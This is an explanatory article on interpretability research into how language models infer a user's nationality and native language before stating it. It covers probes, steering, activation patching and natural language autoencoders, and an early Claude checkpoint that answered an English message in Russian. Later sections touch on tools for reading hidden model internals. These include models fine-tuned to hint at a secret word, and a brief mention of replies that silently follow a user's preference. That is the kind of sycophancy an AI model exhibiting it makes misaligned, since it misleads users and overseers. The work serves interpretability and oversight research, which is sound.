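# What language models infer about a user's nationality and background before they say it

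## What does it mean for a model to know something about you before it says so?

Messages carry traces of the people who write them, such as spelling, grammar, a currency or a first name. A chat model turns these traces into long lists of numbers as it processes the text, and researchers can use those numbers to estimate the writer's age, gender, social class, native language and nationality. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) called this information the "user model" in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, and read four attributes of the user from one open chat model. Chen, Wu and colleagues later reported similar findings across several models in *What Kind of User Are You?* The best-known case, which involves nationality or something close to it, comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente,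 Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and its internal numbers had begun to point to a Russian speaker long before it replied.

### One message, step by step

Suppose someone types: "Hello! I look for flat near university. Which documents I should prepare?"

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "Hello", "!", "I", "look", "for", "flat" and so on. It also wraps the message in chat-template tokens, which separate user and assistant turns. One closes the user's turn and another opens the assistant's reply. Users never see these tokens, but the model processes them like any others.

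The model then swaps each token for a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers (3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that appears in several studies of this subject). A stack of layers updates the vector. Each layer makes two additions to it: an attention module brings in information from other token positions, and a second module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms what has gathered at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of language models, write the update at layer ℓ as

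h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one token position. With about twenty tokens and 28 layers, even this short message produces more than 500 activations, and anyone who wants to study them has to choose where to look.

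At the marker that opens the reply, the model converts the vector from the top layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the first output token. Software appends that token to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose the reply begins "To rent a flat you will usually need" and, three sentences later, includes "as a non-EU citizen, bring your residence permit". The reader can see the model's guess about the user only in the later phrase. Activations from much earlier may have carried that guess, because the scores for the next token show only a small part of what the residual stream holds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists information that earlier researchers recovered from the stream but could not see in the prediction, including a sentence's grammatical structure and the correct answer when the model predicted a wrong one.

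In a chat model, attention lets each position use vectors from itself and earlier positions, while a mask blocks later ones. Without the mask, a model being trained to predict the next token could copy the answer. The MLP processes each position separately. The activation at a position therefore depends only on the token there and the tokens before it.

In the invented message, the missing "a" before "flat" becomes apparent only at "flat". At "for", the writer might still have gone on to type the article, so no method can find the omission in the activation there. The activation at "flat" can reflect it, and by "university" two articles are missing. Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders*, relied on this property when they took four activations from each prompt and treated each as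 the end of a shorter text. Whatever they found at a given position had to come from the words up to that point or from the model's training. Training matters here because a model with a default guess about its users would show that guess at "Hello".

### How researchers read and change an activation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from an activation. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the writer is a native speaker of Russian, it has the form

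p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a vector with one weight for each number in h. The dot product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a constant added to that sum, and σ converts the total into a probability. Researchers fit w and b, without changing the chat model, on texts whose writers they know something about, then test the probe on texts they held back.

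To steer a model, an experimenter replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. The direction can be the probe's own w or the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts. The experimenter can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it. When Chen and colleagues steered their model towards representing the user as having low socioeconomic status, it told the user that no direct flights to Hawaii were available, although it had offered some before steering.

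Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It could be applied to an example from *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024), in which a user asks what color a football is. The spelling "color" suggests an American, whose football is brown, while "colour" suggests someone whose football is black and white. A researcher could run both versions, copy one activation from the "colour" run into the "color" run, and see whether the answer moves away from brown. An activation from the word "colour" itself carries the spelling along with any guess about the writer, so a later position makes a cleaner test. Copying only the part of the activation that lies along a probe's direction narrows the test further.

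### Before what?

Researchers use "before" in three senses, and the evidence for one does not carry over to another.

In the most striking sense, "before" means before the cue that a human reader would notice. In the Russian case, descriptions of Claude's activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the obvious hint in the message. But readers differ in what they notice. A language teacher spots missing articles that most people skim past, and *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) points out that in academic English, a writer's native language shows more in subtle preferences of style than in outright errors. To support a claim in this sense properly, a study would have to give people the same cut-off text and record their guesses. Without those guesses, "before any cue" can only mean "before the cue that the researchers had in mind".

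"Before the first output token that shows the inference" is much easier to establish, and its weakest form is close to trivial. The model computes every output token from activations, so an inference that shapes the reply has to be somewhere in them first. A finding is interesting when the inference is present long before the token that shows it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which the model switched language and found the target language in its activations well before the first word in that language appeared.

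Sometimes a model infers a user's nationality but never states it. There is then no statement for the inference to precede, and the researcher has to read the entire reply, including any visible reasoning, to confirm that the nationality is absent. That finding applies only to the one reply, because the model might state the nationality if it were given the same prompt again or asked a follow-up question.

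### Decodable, used, stated

Saying that a model "knows" something about a user can also mean different claims about the model. The weakest is that its activations carry information about the user, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes that comparison and argues that if mental representation requires nothing more, there is no special obstacle to language models having it. The philosopher Harding proposes a stricter test, on which a system represents a property only if it uses the information for the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this proposal and objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes the notion less general. Experimenters don't have to settle this dispute as long as they say which claim they are testing.

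An attribute is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations of new texts. High accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model represents the attribute, since the probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the label. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract the accuracy it reaches there. Another is to compare the probe with the text floor, the accuracy that a classifier reaches from the wording alone. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* makes this comparison for a related task, detecting whether a prompt subtly presents demographic details as relevant to a decision. The probes scored 0.93 and a classifier that used only word counts scored 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Word counts alone therefore achieved most of the improvement over guessing, and only the remaining 0.11 is evidence that the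 activations add information.

That margin above the floor shows that the model has already extracted some information about the user from the message and represented it in a form that a single weighted sum can pick up. The model computes its activations from the message, so a sufficiently good reader could reach the same conclusion from the text alone. A low score is harder to interpret. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that researchers often take it to mean that the information is absent, but the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot reach.

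An attribute is used if changing it inside the model would change the answer. Jin and colleagues express this as an inequality between two distributions of answers Y,

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

where B is the inferred background and "do" means that the experimenter sets it from outside. They had no way to set B inside the model, so they wrote each question in two styles with the same meaning and compared the replies. This leaves a loophole, because the wording might change the reply directly, with no inference about the writer in between. The loophole is wide. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled that a user was Black or White through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each cue shifted three models' advice. Shifts for the same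 group under different cues correlated at about 0.66. Shifts for different groups under the same cue correlated at about 0.98. The models responded far more to how a prompt signalled identity than to which identity it signalled.

Steering and patching avoid this problem because they don't change the wording, but steering along one direction can disturb several things at once. Removing a direction may also change nothing even though the model uses the information, because other layers or directions can hold copies of it. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) flipped the sign of individual units that they had linked to race and ethnicity. This changed some biased predictions, but much of the bias remained. Researchers also worry about the opposite case, where information is present but has no effect, and Sharma and Le (2026) refer to it in the title of *Encoding Without Influence*.

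A model states an attribute when its output says it explicitly, as in "Since you are from Russia". Giving prices in roubles or replying in Russian reveals the inference without stating it, so these count as signs of use. Asking the model afterwards where it thinks the user comes from produces a statement, but the question adds new tokens and the model computes new activations to answer it, so the answer may not match what a probe would have found in the original message. Chen and colleagues also warn that models often give convincing but wrong explanations of their own output.

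### Nationality and its stand-ins

"Nationality" in this research can refer to at least five things, and for many people they differ. The flat-hunter, for example, could be an ethnic Korean citizen of Kazakhstan who grew up speaking Russian and now lives in Lyon.

| Attribute | The invented writer | What a study might use in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality (citizenship) | Kazakhstan | First name or surname |
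| Country of residence | France | Cities, currencies or institutions in the message |
| Native language | Russian | Grammar and word choice in English |
| Ethnicity | Korean | Surname, language or country of origin |
| Language wanted for the reply | English | Presumed native language |

A model that answered this person in Russian would be right about their native language but wrong about the reply they wanted. Its answer would give no information about their citizenship.

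Native language has the longest research tradition of the five. Native language identification predicts a writer's first language from text in a second one, on the assumption that the first language leaves traces in vocabulary, grammar and errors. Studies of the other attributes often use a related attribute as a proxy. *Examining Scientific Writing Styles from the Perspective of Linguistic Complexity* (2018) describes using surname and location to predict ethnicity, meaning membership of a group with a shared national or cultural tradition, and then using ethnicity to determine native language. The second step fails for the Korean from Kazakhstan. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced stated nationalities with typical names in a test of bias. On questions whose context left the answer open, GPT-4o's error rate with names was 68% of its rate with stated nationalities, and GPT-4o-mini's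 was 76%, so a name has some, but not all, of the effect of a stated nationality.

Probes can pick up these substitutions from their training labels. Hu and colleagues trained race probes on clinical notes. Some notes named the patient's race, while others contained only indirect clues, such as a language or a country of origin. They then looked up the words closest to each probe's direction. For "White", the closest words for the probes trained on indirect clues included "Russian", "Moscow" and "Kremlin". A paper could report such a probe as a race detector when it had mostly learned geography.

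A model may also infer a nationality, but not the right one. Potes Velasco and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts with a single subtle Colombian cue and used a second model to describe Qwen's activations in words. By the end of the prompt, 78% of the descriptions mentioned a nationality, but only 11% mentioned Colombia. These percentages are rough because each is based on only nine or ten descriptions, but the gap is large enough that a study's conclusion could depend on which one it measures.

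A belief about this user also differs from a stereotype about a group. "This writer is Italian" is a belief about one person. "Italians drink espresso standing at the bar" is an association that a model can hold without applying it to anyone, and a novelist's question about Naples may activate it as readily as an Italian's question about rent. A probe trained on Italians who write about Italy cannot separate the two. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* that the attributes models infer from names and occupations line up with stereotypes, so the two are easy to confuse.

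One way to see which evidence drives a model's guess is to make the evidence conflict. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) took English essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers and added a sentence that fitted the wrong country, such as a remark about a quick espresso at the bar. They told the models to ignore it. The score of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 96.5 to 31.0 out of 100, although every sentence the learner had written was still there. The remark was in the first person, so there was some reason to treat it as evidence about the writer, but it outweighed the grammar of the entire essay despite the instruction to ignore it.

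Probes can make a similar error if their only labels are groups, because they must then assign every writer to one. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) added a "no information" class for users whose introductions contained no demographic details, so that a probe could indicate that the model had not yet inferred a user's group.

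## Why did Claude answer an English message in Russian?

While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language, although the prompts gave no reason to switch. A few outside customers who tried early versions occasionally had the same problem, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its pre-release tests of the model. Three months later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a fuller account and the method they had used to investigate it.

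Both documents use the same message as their main example. The writer is awake at three in the morning, drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room. They feel like dying and wonder who would take care of her. The message is in English, but the model replied in Russian. A writer who could not read Russian would have received no help when they may have badly needed it.

The researchers had to search the model's internals for the cause without knowing what to look for. A linear probe has to be trained on labels for a property chosen in advance, and nobody had thought to train one to detect whether the model infers from an English message that the user is a Russian speaker. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no such labels because it describes an activation in ordinary English, and researchers can then read the description for anything odd.

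### How an NLA is built and trained

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short text, then tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the activation's information. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the method uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The activation verbaliser writes a description of each activation, and the activation reconstructor produces a vector from that description.

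The verbaliser never receives the user's message. Its prompt is a fixed request to describe a vector in four or five snippets, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. Software replaces the placeholder's vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbaliser writes its description one token at a time. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after layer ℓ, the layer the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map with an added constant converts its vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

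Training aims to make the average squared distance between the original and the guess as small as possible:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The average E runs over many activations and many sampled descriptions. Because L alone is hard to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

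FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here, h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be from always guessing h̄.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it has never received a layer-ℓ activation in place of a word's vector. The researchers therefore began with a supervised warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each passage and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This stage typically raised the FVE to 0.3–0.4.

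The rest of the training used reinforcement learning, with no more example answers to copy. The verbaliser writes descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one, and training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The loss doesn't require readable English, so a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

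The procedure takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed the same recipe on the smaller Qwen3-8B. They ran 500 rounds, each with 256 activations and eight descriptions per activation, or about a million descriptions in total.

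The verbaliser is not asked about the user, so if "Russian" turns up in a description, the prompt did not put it there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give such unprompted output more weight because a tool that answers questions could simply guess when asked whether the model takes the user for a Russian. But the FVE score covers the whole activation, so one wrong word about the writer may hardly change the score. About 95% of the training text resembled web pages and books more than chats, which may be why the descriptions often call a user's message "the text". This makes them harder to interpret.

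### "Russian" before "vodka"

The system card traces the example word by word. At "next", the sixth word of the message, the tool's description included "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", the tenth, it included "broken English, likely translated from Russian". Both descriptions came before "vodka", the thirteenth word. Anthropic calls the tool an "activation oracle" in the card and promises to explain its training later. The tool is almost certainly an early form of the NLA that the company presented in May.

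Taken literally, both descriptions are wrong, because the text opens in English and the English up to that point is fine. NLA descriptions often get such details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur across tokens, and the recurring theme here was Russian.

Anthropic also checked the example with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a small number of active "features", each a direction from a large learned set. A feature representing Russia began to fire at "next" too. Researchers label a feature partly by the output tokens it makes more likely, which in this case included "Russia" and "Moscow". The agreement is valuable because a sparse autoencoder involves little more than a matrix multiplication and a cutoff, so unlike a verbaliser, it has almost no capacity to invent a plausible story.

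Neither document identifies a cue the model could have picked up from the six words or from whatever markers or instructions came before them. One candidate is the bare "Mom" at the start, since Russian speakers usually leave out "my" when they mention a parent, and a translation might preserve that. But many Americans do the same, so it would be very weak evidence to anyone who had not learned to look for it.

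Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "vodka", the obvious cue, with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. The switch to Russian therefore did not depend on the word "vodka", which fits the earlier signs of Russian in the activations. The test is limited because the rest of the message stayed the same, including everything after the drink, and the paper gives no count of how often each version produced a Russian reply. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so those two proportions would be more informative than a single successful swap. Changing a word in the prompt also cannot show that the activation at "next" affected the reply.

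To see whether the pattern held more widely, the researchers took five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They generated a description at every token and searched them for names of languages. In each transcript, the language of the eventual reply appeared repeatedly well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

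This makes it hard to dismiss the result as noise from a tool that often mentions foreign languages. If the descriptions in each transcript had named one of the five languages at random, they would have matched the reply in all five transcripts only once in 3,125 attempts. However, the search counts "Russian" the same way whether the description concerns a Russian speaker, a translation from Russian, a Russian drink or a reply in Russian.

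### The malformed training data

Since the languages often showed up before any plausible cue, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example prompts and replies. They thought someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. When they searched the training data, they found examples of this.

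Such examples would teach a model to look for a hidden native language because of how fine-tuning penalises errors. For each token of the example reply, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the English prompts in the training set have a foreign reply, divided equally among five languages. If a model cannot tell these prompts from the rest, the best it can do is give Russian a probability of 0.002 at the start of the reply, and the penalty is about 6.2 whenever the reply is Russian. If some trace of the Russian original raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty drops to about 0.7. Because this drop is large, training strengthens whatever helps the model detect a translation, which could be an odd turn of phrase, a missing possessive, a brand of food or a typical worry.

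The guess was also correct within the faulty examples. The prompts had originally been in Russian, and the training process counted a Russian reply as correct. The model learned an accurate rule from bad data, then applied that rule to prompts where it did harm.

In its summary, Anthropic writes that NLAs helped to discover the data "that caused this", but the paper more cautiously presents the data as support for the hypothesis. Neither account reports a direct test, which would train two copies of the model, one with the faulty examples and one without, and compare how often they switch languages. Still, the researchers described an unusual fault before they looked for it and then found it, which is much better evidence than an explanation fitted to the data afterwards.

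Models can also switch languages without any known fault of this kind. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, fine-tuned five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and found unexpected Chinese, Russian or Korean in 0.05% to 3.45% of replies, with most rates under 1%. They included replies with a single stray character, a much milder failure than Claude's. Still, their results mean that a switch to Russian is not, on its own, a sign that a model has formed a view about the user.

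### The user or the reply?

Anthropic's researchers described what they had found in three different ways. The system card refers to the user's native language in its text and to an "inferred preferred language" in the caption of its chart. In the later paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the model was representing the user as Russian. These three can differ, as they do for the flat-hunter from Kazakhstan. The description at "sitting" can also be read as treating "Russian" as a property of the text. In the faulty training data, the model needed to recognise that a text was a translation, regardless of who had written the original.

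Several observations suggest that the early signal concerned the writer or the text rather than the reply. The two descriptions quoted in the system card refer to the text and to a user's message, and neither mentions a reply. The Russia feature promoted the names of a country and a city, whereas a feature that mainly produced Russian text would more likely promote Russian words. That inference is only suggestive, because features often don't match their labels exactly. For example, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) showed that the feature for a language responded less strongly to a noun in that language when the preceding words were in another language. Such features therefore depend on the surrounding context as well as the token itself.

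Better evidence comes from essays, where the model has no reply to plan. Bazzani and Mossing used 849 English essays by people with nine first languages, including Chinese, Thai, Urdu, Arabic and English, and removed essays that gave away the writer's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B to name that language, using 32 phrasings of the question. They gave it either the essay or only NLA descriptions of its own activations at five random points in the essay. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing. An essay in English continues in English, so a plan to switch languages cannot explain the result. The activations evidently held information about the writer that the model did not report when asked directly, although some of the gain may come from the verbaliser's own ability to guess the language. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the essays alone, so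 English prose contains many clues that a strong model can use.

One reason to suspect a plan is that the researchers picked all five transcripts because the model had switched language, and the language in the descriptions always matched that of the reply. Deng and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce such a switch. In the open models they studied, a feature for Chinese grew stronger over the few tokens before the first unexpected Chinese one. They then subtracted the feature's direction from the final layer's activation at the last token before the switch. Larger subtractions prevented more of the switches, while subtracting the feature for English made little difference. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which retells the experiment, treats the rise as a possible early warning of a switch.

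These measurements were taken inside the reply, right next to the switch, whereas Claude's "Russian" appeared near the start of the user's message. Timing alone does not rule out a plan, because models can prepare output some way ahead. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, its NLA descriptions mentioned "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before it began the second. But nobody has shown that the early signal in Claude led to a late rise like the one in the open models.

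*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found language-specific features mainly in the early and late layers. It also found that English needed fewer features that fire on most tokens of a language, which suggests that models output English by default and need an additional signal to output other languages. If Claude works in a similar way, "Russian" in a description of a layer about two-thirds of the way through could be a fact about the message that later layers, at later tokens, use to select the output language, and is no sign that the model was processing the message in Russian.

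A technique called the logit lens could test this. It applies the model's final output step to vectors from earlier layers to show which words the model would produce if it stopped there. *LinguaMap* (2026) uses it to compare English and the target language from layer to layer. Applying it to the marker that opens Claude's reply could show at which layer Russian words become more likely than English ones. Anthropic has not published such a measurement.

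In other models, a belief about the user has little influence on the language of the reply. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave two open models synthetic conversations that revealed how well a user knew Korean and English, followed by a question that mixed the two. When the question had Korean grammar with some English words, the Korean model EXAONE-3.5 nearly always answered in the same mixture. For English speakers with limited Korean, it chose a suitable form only 2% of the time. When the question had English grammar and the user was a Korean speaker with limited English, it chose a suitable form 19% of the time. The replies showed faint signs of influence from the user's stronger language, but the form of the latest question mattered far more. *OLA* (2026) found that even cruder cues, such as the share of each script and the language of the last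 word, affected the language of replies to mixed Korean and English prompts.

All of those cues favored an English reply to the message about the sleeping mother. Something in early versions of Opus 4.6 must have been strong enough to override them, and the faulty training data is a good candidate. The most likely explanation therefore combines the two readings. The activations at the user's words represented the message as coming from a Russian speaker or a Russian original, and fine-tuning had taught the model to answer such messages in Russian. In the faulty examples, the writer's language always matched the language of the reply, so those examples did not train the model to distinguish the two.

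An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by telling the model to answer in English. The instruction would have to come before the message to affect the activations at the user's words. If "Russian" then disappeared from the descriptions, it probably reflected a plan for the reply. If it stayed while the model answered in English, it concerned the writer or the text.

NLAs also allow a more direct intervention. For the rhyming couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, then steered the model with the difference between the two. In about half of the attempts, the couplet's rhyme changed to match. Changing "Russian" to "American" in the same way could show whether the early signal influences the language of the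 reply, but their account of the language switching does not include this test.

### How much can five transcripts show?

The five transcripts show that a chat model can represent a particular foreign language while it processes an English message, long before it writes anything in that language. Every transcript ended in a switch, so they can't show how often this happens. The activations of Opus 4.6 may also have pointed to Russian, Hindi or Portuguese in thousands of conversations where it answered in English. In that case, the inference would be routine and the switch would be a separate fault. If such signals were rare in ordinary conversations, the inference itself would look like a product of the bad data. A sample of similar messages with English replies would help to decide between these possibilities.

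Another limitation is that the results come from an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. Its training had rewarded it for detecting foreign writers from their English, so it probably did this more readily than a model trained on clean data would. The results are therefore weak evidence about the released version and even weaker evidence about other companies' models.

The faulty data may also have affected the verbaliser, which begins as a copy of the model it describes. Anthropic usually makes that copy after supervised fine-tuning or early in reinforcement learning. If the copy had already learned from the mismatched examples, it too could write "Russian" on slight evidence. This would be a variant of text inversion, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the usual objection to methods of this kind. The verbaliser would recover some of the wording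 from the activation and itself infer the writer's background from it. The Russia feature makes this less likely for the message about the mother, because the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, which is not a copy of the model. The system card mentions no such check for the Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish transcripts.

It is also unclear whether the model's guess was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the cues spurious, but neither document identifies the message's author or source. If the message came from the same set of translated prompts as the faulty examples, its author may well have been a Russian speaker, and the model would have detected a real translation from very little text.

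## How far can a written description of an activation be trusted?

Suppose a verbaliser receives the activation at the sixth word of a message and writes that the user is Russian. The model may have inferred this and encoded it in the activation. Or the activation may carry only the words of the message, which the verbaliser recovers and uses to make the inference itself. The verbaliser may also tend to write "Russian" whatever activation it receives. In the last two cases, the description gives no information about who the model thought the user was.

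All of these are possible because the verbaliser is a full language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbaliser could infer more than the activation encodes, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description.

### Errors that anyone can check

Some claims in a description are about the input text, so a reader can check them against it. A claim that the text shows to be false is a confabulation. In a typical example from Bazzani and Mossing, the text announced an event at which Cornell's Korean Language Program would hand out prizes. The description correctly mentioned a Korean language event at an American university, but it placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago and added students from China.

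To look for patterns in such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages. A smaller Claude model then extracted the checkable claims and judged each one. Claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about named people or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject.

A description of a user's origin can be close to a theme, such as "not a native speaker", or a detail, such as "Thai". For the Colombian prompts of Potes Velasco and colleagues, most descriptions at the end of a prompt mentioned a nationality, but few mentioned the right one. If a description includes "Russian", it is therefore safer to conclude that the activation points to somewhere foreign, perhaps in Eastern Europe, than to Russia specifically.

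The researchers also generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had appeared at earlier tokens too. This makes sense for errors that arise by chance when the verbaliser picks its words, since those are unlikely to repeat. But an error with a steady cause will also recur, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbaliser describes them all. If it had learned to write "Russian" for any slightly unusual English, it would do so at token after token.

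The reconstructor offers another check. Take a description z, delete one claim c, and measure how much worse the rebuilt activation becomes:

Δ(c) = ‖h − AR(z without c)‖² − ‖h − AR(z)‖²

A large Δ means the claim helped rebuild the activation h. On average, Δ was larger for true claims than for false ones, and larger for false claims related to the passage than for unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy in individual texts, so the size of Δ for a single mention of "Russian" would be weak evidence of whether the claim is true.

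All these results concern claims about the text. "The model believes the user is Russian" is a claim about the model, so there is no passage to check it against. The rate of confabulation for such claims is unknown and could be higher than for claims about the text.

### Text inversion

A description can be true and still reveal nothing about what the model inferred. Jakkli and colleagues (2026) call this problem text inversion in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. They tested activation oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to answer a researcher's questions about another model's activations. About 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples ask for words just before or after a position in a text, so an oracle becomes good at recovering nearby words. If those words mention modular arithmetic, an answer that the model is uncertain about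 modular arithmetic may only paraphrase them.

The researchers therefore designed tasks in which the nearby text would not help. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the work, describes them. In one task, Qwen3-32B worked on problems, some of which lacked a fact needed to solve them. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from its work on the complete problems and inserted them into its work on the incomplete ones. Each phrase then had identical tokens in both contexts, but only one context lacked the fact. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer in both contexts when asked whether information was missing.

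It did no better on other tasks. For arithmetic problems, it kept predicting 10 or 12, even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369. It scored 0.60 at detecting replies that had followed the user's preference without saying so, where guessing would score 0.5. A probe scored 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers tested the probe on its own training examples, which inflates its score.

Another experiment looked at moments when Qwen began to doubt its reasoning. The researchers edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause of the doubt, but kept the tokens at that moment the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, each time repeating a keyword from just before the tokens it was reading.

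An oracle can also answer without using the activation. Jakkli and colleagues asked one about subjects that Chinese models avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. It sometimes gave better answers when it received no activation, because it was itself a copy of Qwen and already contained the facts. But oracles can still be useful. When the researchers steered the model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

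### Guessing a country from a name

The same two problems affect claims about where a person comes from. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on biographies of invented people. They then gave the activations to a decoder, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, and asked it about those people, including their country of origin. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) had introduced this kind of decoder in *LatentQA*.

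When the biographies gave people countries that fitted their names, the decoder was right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the countries among the people, it was right 3% of the time, and its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target model had learned. With made-up names and countries, it was never right. A decoder that reported what the target model had learned should have done about equally well in all three conditions.

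The decoder evidently relied on associations between names and countries, which may have been its own or the target model's. The target model had also learned these associations before fine-tuning, so its activations may have contained the stereotype alongside the new fact. The new fact may also have been hard to find in the activations. In a related test with at most ten possible countries, a linear probe identified the right one only 18% of the time.

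Li and colleagues also tested text inversion alone. They trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then had another model answer factual questions from the rebuilt text. On questions about a country's currency, this method scored 0.79, the same as the decoder that worked directly on the activations.

### A case that text inversion cannot explain

The best evidence that an NLA can do more comes from an experiment in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. The researchers took four open models and fine-tuned three versions of each to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They kept the verbalisers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained for the original models, so none had been trained on the fine-tuned versions. They gave all three versions of each model the same prompts, which contained none of the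 three words.

Within those prompts, descriptions included a version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, neither text inversion nor the verbaliser's habits can explain the difference.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much one mention is worth. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the mention = odds before × P(mention | the model holds it) / P(mention | it does not)

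The least favourable figures give a ratio of 12 / 2.8, or about 4. Suppose a model takes the writer to be Russian in 2% of English messages (an invented figure). If "Russian" were as informative as the secret words, a single mention in a description would raise the probability that the model had made this inference from 2% to about 8%. More mentions would raise it further, but by less than applying the ratio each time would suggest, because neighbouring descriptions are not independent.

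The real ratio for a nationality could be much better or much worse. Fine-tuning had planted the secret word in the model, whereas the model guesses a nationality from the user's message. A verbaliser that recovers enough of the message can make the same guess. This experiment therefore shows that NLAs can report hidden information, but not that they do so when they describe a user.

### Does it help to ask no question?

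Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust the word "Russian" more when the verbaliser produces it unprompted than when an oracle gives it in answer to a question, because a question can suggest its own answer and the verbaliser has "no similar cue to default to". The verbaliser also receives one activation instead of the whole conversation, which the researchers speculate makes it less able to draw its own inferences.

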